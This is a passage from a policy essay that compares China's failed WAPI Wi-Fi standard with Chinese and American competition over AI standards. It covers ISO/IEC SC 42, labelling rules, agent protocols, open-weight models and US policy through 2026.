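- Common standards make it easier to pool data and connect AI systems, which increases their economic value.
- Standards for testing products such as service robots could prevent accidents that would turn the public against AI.
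- Officials wanted a "right to speak", meaning influence over international rules, because they felt that China had been absent when others wrote the rules of the internet.

Chinese delegates had made a similar complaint about exclusion during the WAPI dispute at ISO. The WAPI drafting group had included only Chinese organisations, but the Chinese subsidiaries of Intel and IBM were among the more than 30 organisations that contributed to the government's 2018 white paper on AI standards.

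Ding and his co-authors still saw a danger that China's assertive approach could cause technological lock-in, in which users cannot easily leave an inferior technology because so much already depends on it. In July 2020 Ding compared the American and Chinese strategies for AI standards in *Balancing Standards*, a commentary for the National Bureau of Asian Research.

### The 2021 essay

Ding set out his argument most fully in April 2021, in one of the four essays in *Navigating China’s Growing Digital Influence* (de La Bruyère, Kania and colleagues, 2021). He began with evidence that China's influence was rising. Submissions by Chinese institutions and companies to ISO and the IEC were growing by 20 per cent a year. In 2019 Chinese organisations sent the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, 830 technical documents on wired communications, more than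 South Korea, the United States and Japan combined. The number of ISO and IEC committee secretariats China held had risen by about 70 per cent in a decade. Huawei held the third-largest number of patents essential to 5G, behind Samsung and Qualcomm.

Ding took two risks seriously. One was that standards can carry political values. Some researchers had warned that Chinese network proposals would give operators more control and make surveillance easier. The other was that China might use standards to favour its exports, for instance by making infrastructure investment conditional on accepting them.

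Ding cites Suttmeier's 2005 article to support his claim that Beijing's approach has a "techno-nationalist" bent, promoting Chinese standards "in opposition to international standards". This describes the 2003 WAPI mandate well, but it leaves out what was new in Suttmeier's argument, a techno-nationalism that works through globalisation. A government taking that approach wants its standards to become the international ones. Most of Ding's evidence, such as the growth in submissions and committee posts, fits this newer kind better than the kind he describes.

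He then explained why the numbers may overstate China's influence. Standards bodies reject a high proportion of Chinese submissions before the later stages of drafting. Many Chinese provinces and cities pay companies according to how many proposals they submit, and some participants split one proposal into several to raise the count. This is a serious problem for two of Ding's own indicators, the 20 per cent growth rate and the 830 documents, which count what Chinese organisations submitted without showing how much the committees adopted.

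Committee posts are also an uncertain guide to influence. Ding knew of no systematic evidence that working groups with Chinese leaders were more likely to adopt Chinese companies' proposals. Some chairs may show favouritism, while others may try to keep politics out of the work. Japanese figures showed that China still had fewer chairs and vice-chairs on ISO and IEC committees than the United States or Germany. For AI, Ding cited a Peking University master's thesis by Francis Devlin, which found "moderate levels" of Chinese representation and exaggerated fears among Western governments. A single master's thesis is weak evidence for a general conclusion about a field that was only a few years old.

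### Lenovo's vote

Ding's best example of divided Chinese interests is Lenovo's vote on 5G. In May 2018 it became widely known in China that the company had supported a technology led by the American firm Qualcomm over a Huawei alternative. Both were error-correcting codes, which let a phone reconstruct data damaged by interference. The final standard uses Qualcomm's preferred type of code for data and Huawei's for control signals.

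Ding treats the vote as part of a longer pattern, citing Yao and Suttmeier, who found in 2004 that Chinese companies may support the standards of foreign technology leaders over those of the Chinese state and other Chinese companies. They expected "increasingly complex and cross-cutting cleavages" as a result. This lesson of the WAPI period matters most to Ding's argument because, if Chinese companies vote according to their commercial interests, one cannot measure China's influence by counting its delegates. Lenovo had been on both sides of such a divide, since it belonged to the WAPI drafting group but also sold ordinary Wi-Fi laptops.

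The episode also shows the limits of that independence. Many people in China attacked Lenovo as unpatriotic, and its founder had to defend the company. Other Chinese companies could see that voting for a foreign technology might provoke a similar backlash, so the vote is better evidence of how independently Chinese companies acted before 2018 than after it.

Ding added that Chinese participation could benefit the United States. If Chinese standards moved closer to international ones, foreign companies would find it easier to sell in China. He noted that Chinese payments for American intellectual property had already grown from $755 million in 1999 to $8.3 billion in 2017.

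### Blind giants

Ding did not want the United States to respond by copying China's state-led system. He borrowed the economist Paul David's 1987 description of governments as "blind giants" in standard-setting. A government has the most power over a technology before companies and users commit to one design. Officials also know the least about the technology then, so they may lock in a worse standard than the market would have produced. If they wait, they learn more, but by then existing users and equipment limit what they can change.

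China mandated WAPI after Wi-Fi had spread but before outside cryptographers had examined the Chinese design, so the mandate had the disadvantages of acting both late and early. Ding applied David's argument to AI and big data, where the main risk in 2021 was that governments would act too early.

He recommended smaller reforms instead. He wanted the United States to support its government experts throughout the writing of a standard and help pay for major meetings on American soil. Such meetings depend on letting foreign engineers in, as the visa refusals before the 2004 WAPI meeting in Orlando had shown. He also wanted Washington to encourage standards bodies to adopt stricter eligibility rules and stronger anonymous voting, to limit pressure from the Chinese government. Lenovo's experience supports anonymity, because the company came under attack only after the public learned how it had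 voted.

Ding also wanted American companies to remain free to form alliances with Chinese ones. Some had recently stopped working with Huawei on 5G standards, which had put them at a disadvantage.

### The case for greater alarm

Emily de La Bruyère, a co-founder of the consulting firm Horizon Advisory, took a much darker view in the opening essay of the same collection. She based it on speeches by Xi Jinping, official documents and Chinese journal articles about making China a "network great power". She concluded that China wants to define the architecture of the digital era, including 5G, digital payments and logistics platforms, much as the United States shaped the system after the Second World War. In her account, setting the rules that other countries' technology must follow matters more in this contest than having the best technology.

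She called China's method "asymmetric integration", meaning that China makes itself essential to the international division of labour while keeping its own system relatively closed. This is close to what Yao and Suttmeier described in 2004, and it fits the WAPI licensing rule.

De La Bruyère and Ding therefore disagree less about China's aims than about its chances of achieving them. Official speeches are good evidence of what Chinese leaders want, but not of whether foreign companies and committees will cooperate. The WAPI mandate had clear official backing and a large home market, and it still failed. De La Bruyère could reasonably answer that China in 2004 depended heavily on imported chips and had no company with Huawei's later strength in 5G. WAPI's failure shows that ambition was not enough for a weak latecomer, but it is weaker evidence of what a stronger China can do.

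Similar warnings have continued, including in a 2025 Wall Street Journal opinion article, *If the U.S. Doesn’t Set Global Tech Standards, China Will*, which argues that China wants to dominate technical standards and is filling a gap left by a gradual American withdrawal. Its main example is New IP, a redesign of the internet that Chinese engineers proposed at a United Nations telecoms forum in 2019. The article describes New IP as a system for surveillance and censorship. China shelved the proposal after Western governments opposed it, so New IP is stronger evidence of Chinese ambition than of Chinese control over standards bodies.

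Ding also wanted the United States to participate more in standards work, so the two sides partly agree on the remedy. The size of the threat still matters because it affects what else governments do. In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) warned that the United States might overreact to China's activities and undermine the international standards system.

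## AI standards rivalry since 2017 compared with WAPI

The main international committee for AI standards, SC 42, belongs to JTC 1, the same joint committee of ISO and the IEC in which WAPI lost its ballot in 2006. JTC 1 decided to create SC 42 at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, and delegates first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) still holds the secretariat. The chair is Wael Diab, whose term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO. He worked for Huawei in 2018, but a list of officers from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) puts him under the American national body, so his job at Huawei is weak evidence of Chinese control.

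Ding and colleagues counted 19 full members of SC 42 around the time of the Beijing meeting. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists 49 voting members and 26 observers. In late 2024 a Chinese engineer led the working group on computational methods, one of five main groups, and the leaders of the other four came from Canada, the United States, Ireland and Japan. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative, so no single country can push a text through.

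SC 42 had published 40 documents by 2025 and was working on 61 more. Most deal with terminology, data quality, testing, risk and management. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for its AI systems and assess their risks, and outside auditors can certify compliance. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 follows the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for information security.

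### China's committees and plans

China's national committee mirroring SC 42 had 602 member companies in July 2025, whereas the ministry had designed the WAPI drafting group for 26 members. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), by a European standards expert posted to China, says that the country had published 83 national AI standards by July 2025. The committee wanted to turn more Chinese standards into international ones, and it had 106 experts registered with SC 42, roughly an eighth of the total. *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) calls the system "state-guided but enterprise-led" and reports that research institutes and private companies drafted all the national AI standards it examined.

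In December 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up a second AI standards committee. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024) reported that its 41 members included managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. A year later the committee had more than 800 member organisations, and SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* raised the possibility of competition between the two committees.

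The government's targets were well below the totals it now announces. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued with three other agencies, called for China to create more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and take part in developing at least 20 international ones. In August 2026 the ministry counted nearly 200 "key" AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). In November the market regulator announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides these into 29 general standards and 49 for particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

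The figure of 78 probably includes unfinished drafts and work in many committees besides SC 42. In July 2025 the national committee's own international working group claimed six published international standards. Ding's warning about counting Chinese submissions also applies here. One of the projects, a Chinese-led SC 42 guideline on reducing the risks of generative AI, is still significant because no older international standard competes with it.

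China's diplomatic plans support the existing bodies and add a new one. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (July 2025, as published by the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf) endorses the role of ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). On 17 July 2026 Chinese agencies issued a further plan for international cooperation, covering eight areas that include open-source development and access to computing power (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). At the conference where they issued it, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai.

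### American policy

The Biden administration published a national strategy for standards in critical technologies in May 2023. It treated standards as a security matter but left the technical work to experts. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put more weight on spreading American technology. According to *Strategic technology competition revisited*, by Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, the plan describes open models as having geostrategic value and supports international approaches that "counter authoritarian influence".

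Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that, in practice, export controls have dominated the international part of the plan. They say the administration has treated multilateral standards bodies as an obstacle to innovation. Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, describes cuts to the State Department's cyber diplomacy and American withdrawals from several international forums. ANSI has nevertheless kept its position in SC 42, because American participation depends largely on companies and private bodies.

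The US government also promotes AI exports directly. By July 2026, 78 companies had applied to the Commerce Department's AI Exports Program, but many of the largest AI companies doubted that it would raise foreign sales much. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a report that a government order, since reversed, had also unnerved executives by making Anthropic cut off foreign access to its latest models.

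### Six features compared

| Feature | WAPI | AI standards in late 2026 | Similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State mandate and large home market | Ban on non-compliant Wi-Fi equipment | Compulsory labelling and content rules; most technical standards voluntary | Partly |
| Security justification | WEP's flaws and fear of foreign spying | Fraud, deepfakes and political stability | Yes, but broader |
| Secrecy | Cipher disclosed only to selected Chinese companies | Published standards and many open-weight models | No |
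| Exclusion of foreign firms | Access only through Chinese competitors | Some foreign participation in drafting; content rules deter foreign services | Partly |
| Entrenched incumbent | Wi-Fi | None for most safety rules; strong in chip software | Depends on the technology |
| Venue of decision | Chinese agencies, then ISO and the IEC | The same, plus the ITU, new diplomatic bodies and the market | Partly |

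Some Chinese AI rules are harder to internationalise than WAPI because they extend the meaning of security to political content. Engineers anywhere could test whether WAPI protected a radio link, but a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank includes a category for "sensitive politics", which covers territorial sovereignty and major national policies. Wong and Fedasiuk treat such rules as evidence that model safety in China has so far meant regime security first. A foreign standards body could adopt the benchmark's scoring method but would have little reason to adopt its list of forbidden answers.

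The barriers to foreign companies also differ from WAPI's. Foreign subsidiaries contributed to the 2018 white paper, and a foreign company does not need a Chinese competitor's permission to read the current standards. But it must register any generative AI service it offers to the public and make the service's output reflect "core socialist values". Many American companies would refuse to do that even if the technical specifications were free.

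Among AI standards, those for chip software most closely resemble WAPI's contest with an incumbent. China's national committee has published a common interface for different makers' AI accelerators and is drafting others for the compilers that translate AI programs into chip instructions. These are compatibility standards in a field where Nvidia's CUDA software already has the installed base. The Chinese interface standard is a recommended national standard, marked GB/T, whereas the WAPI standards were compulsory and marked GB.

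Intel's 2004 threat to withhold chips worked because China had no adequate substitute. American export controls now already restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips, so Chinese buyers have less to lose by moving to a domestic interface than they did in 2004. A compulsory switch would still be expensive for Chinese developers whose programs depend on CUDA.

### Rules that can coexist

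A laptop and an access point must use the same security protocol to connect. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, does not determine whether products work together. If a German company follows it and a Chinese supplier follows a different management standard, the supplier's software still runs. Two regimes can therefore coexist, though a company that sells under both pays for two sets of tests, records and audits. China's committee has in any case adopted the international standards for AI terminology and management systems.

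Having to comply with two sets of rules can still be a serious barrier. A Chinese security specification for generative AI, TC260-003, tells developers to sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that if other countries copied this, an American developer would have to build a separate model, leave the market or accept the censorship. Chinese developers would already comply. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to compete harder in this field, but their argument about relative costs is sound even if one does not share that aim.

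China's rule on labelling AI-generated content is an example of a domestic mandate with a public specification. The standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025 together with government measures that make labelling compulsory. Providers must tell users, visibly or audibly, that AI made the content, and add a hidden label identifying the provider to the file's metadata.

A foreign company that serves Chinese users mainly has to change its software, check that the labels survive editing and keep up with a second set of rules. It does not have to retrain its model. One image file can hold both the Chinese metadata and Content Credentials, a labelling system backed by Adobe, Microsoft and others. Chinese companies have to do the same work at home and may need additional labels for foreign markets.

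A WAPI-style labelling rule would have disclosed the metadata format only to selected Chinese companies. Foreign developers would have had to show parts of their products to competitors, as chipmakers would have under the 2003 licensing rule. Chinese start-ups outside the chosen group would have needed licences too, and their exports would have carried labels that foreign platforms could not read. The secrecy would also have defeated the purpose of the rule, because a label is useful only if many programs can detect it.

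### Protocols for AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by using software tools and online services. To work across different companies' products, they need agreed ways to find a service, send a request and prove that they have permission. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents pass tasks to one another. Both companies later transferred their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects.

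Like Wi-Fi security standards, these are compatibility standards, so a company that chooses a different protocol may lose access to other companies' services. Formal committees may also be late to set standards. China's 2024 guidelines list agents as an area for standards, but SC 42's working group on applications planned only to identify possible agent projects over the following 36 months. Companies could settle on a de facto standard before then.

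If China required every AI agent sold there to use a national protocol and gave the identity-checking software only to selected Chinese companies, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose few direct sales, because they do not offer their models in China. The rule would do more harm to foreign retailers, banks and manufacturers whose agents place orders with Chinese suppliers. They would need a Chinese partner to connect, and that partner might learn about their customers and prices.

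Chinese companies would also be hurt. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have added support for the Model Context Protocol and would have to maintain two systems or lose access to foreign tools. Lenovo and other Chinese laptop makers were in a similar position in 2004, since their products depended on Wi-Fi.

Software makes such a split easier to bridge. A gateway can translate requests from one protocol to another, whereas most Wi-Fi equipment in 2004 needed new chips to support WAPI. Permissions are harder to translate than messages because the receiving system cannot check each agent's identity directly and must rely on the gateway. Whoever runs the gateway could also monitor or block the traffic. A Chinese mandate for agents would probably cause less disruption than the WAPI deadline threatened to cause, but it could give the state more lasting control over connections between Chinese and foreign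 systems.

### Open-weight models as a route around the committees

Chinese AI companies have products that foreign buyers want, which WAPI's promoters never had. Many publish open-weight models, releasing the trained numerical parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had reached nearly a billion downloads, and that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, ranked in the top three on one performance index.

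In *China's AI Gambit*, a 2025 essay, the Chinese robotics researcher and entrepreneur Liu proposes a strategy for turning this popularity into influence over standards. He recommends "code-as-standard", in which China would export products with its open-source standards built in, so that the standards become established through adoption instead of a committee vote. His model is TCP/IP, the set of protocols on which the internet runs. The US Defense Department required every computer on its network to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983 or lose its connection. It also paid for versions for the main types of computer, and one version reached universities as part of a freely available operating system.

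Liu's example shows that a government can successfully mandate a compatibility standard. The American government controlled the network and helped users get the code, whereas China tried to impose WAPI on a commercial market while restricting access to the cipher. The comparison suggests that Chinese open-weight developers have corrected one of WAPI's worst mistakes.

Partnerships with developing countries could add to the effect. Wong and Fedasiuk cite more than $22 billion in Chinese digital infrastructure investments and contracts across 106 countries since 2017, and joint AI standards announced with Laos and Cambodia. A government that buys Chinese data centres and models may find it convenient to use Chinese rules as well. Zhu and colleagues studied 38 Chinese policy documents and found that the most common tool in them was the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure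 programme.

There are therefore substantial reasons not to rely on the 2006 defeat as a precedent. WAPI had almost no users when China took it to ISO, but Chinese AI developers can win users abroad before they seek committee approval, or never seek it. Zhu and colleagues argue that governments can influence a contest between standards only while many designs are still competing, and that Wi-Fi had passed this stage when China intervened. Much of AI is still at this stage, so timing also favours Chinese developers.

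But downloading a model does not commit anyone to a Chinese standard. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, let developers send requests in a format compatible with OpenAI's, so customers can switch to or from their models with few changes. Liu concedes that China trails the United States in its open-source community and its influence over standards, and he recommends distributing Chinese tools through GitHub and Hugging Face, both American platforms.

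Some Chinese rules do reach foreign users inside the models. Wong and Fedasiuk report that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989, and that political content from the training data remains when researchers remove the basic filters. This gives China influence abroad, but it may also put off buyers who want a neutral system. Closed American models raise a different trust problem, because customers cannot inspect them and the US government can interrupt access, as the Anthropic order showed. Chinese developers can now criticize their American competitors for a lack of openness, as ISO members once criticized WAPI.

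That advantage depends on Beijing's continued support for openness. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreign users download the companies' model weights. Restrictions would weaken a route to foreign adoption that WAPI lacked.

China cannot depend on developing countries to support it as a bloc either. In May 2026 Basu wrote that they had not backed China's proposed institutions, even where they used Chinese AI products. The founding of WAICO two months later made this partly out of date, but joining an organisation is a smaller commitment than adopting its leading member's technical rules. Zhu and colleagues also cite research finding that China's many bilateral standards agreements have had little practical effect.

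Sheehan and Feldgoise describe two further obstacles in the formal committees. A country must get its proposal through a consensus process and then persuade companies to use a standard that is normally voluntary. The ITU is a weaker barrier because governments have more influence there. They warn that China could get a domestic standard approved at the ITU and then make it compulsory at home as an "international" one, which would help shield it from a WTO complaint. China's original application to ISO offered a similar benefit for WAPI.

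Sheehan and Feldgoise's warning about American overreaction rests partly on comments that 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, sent to the US government about Chinese participation in standards bodies. Only one described a case of undue influence, and two more expressed concern about it. Some may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China, so the authors treated their conclusion as tentative. They advised the US government to monitor abuses and support American participants, and warned that shutting China out could destroy the international standards system.

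Some evidence already supported the warning. After the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, several standards groups, including the IEEE and the Wi-Fi Alliance, briefly restricted the company's activities. According to Zhu and colleagues, working with Huawei on standards remained legally risky for Western companies until the US government resolved the matter a few years later. Sheehan and Feldgoise also wrote that Washington could damage the system by cutting public funding, and that risk has grown as the administration has retreated from international bodies.
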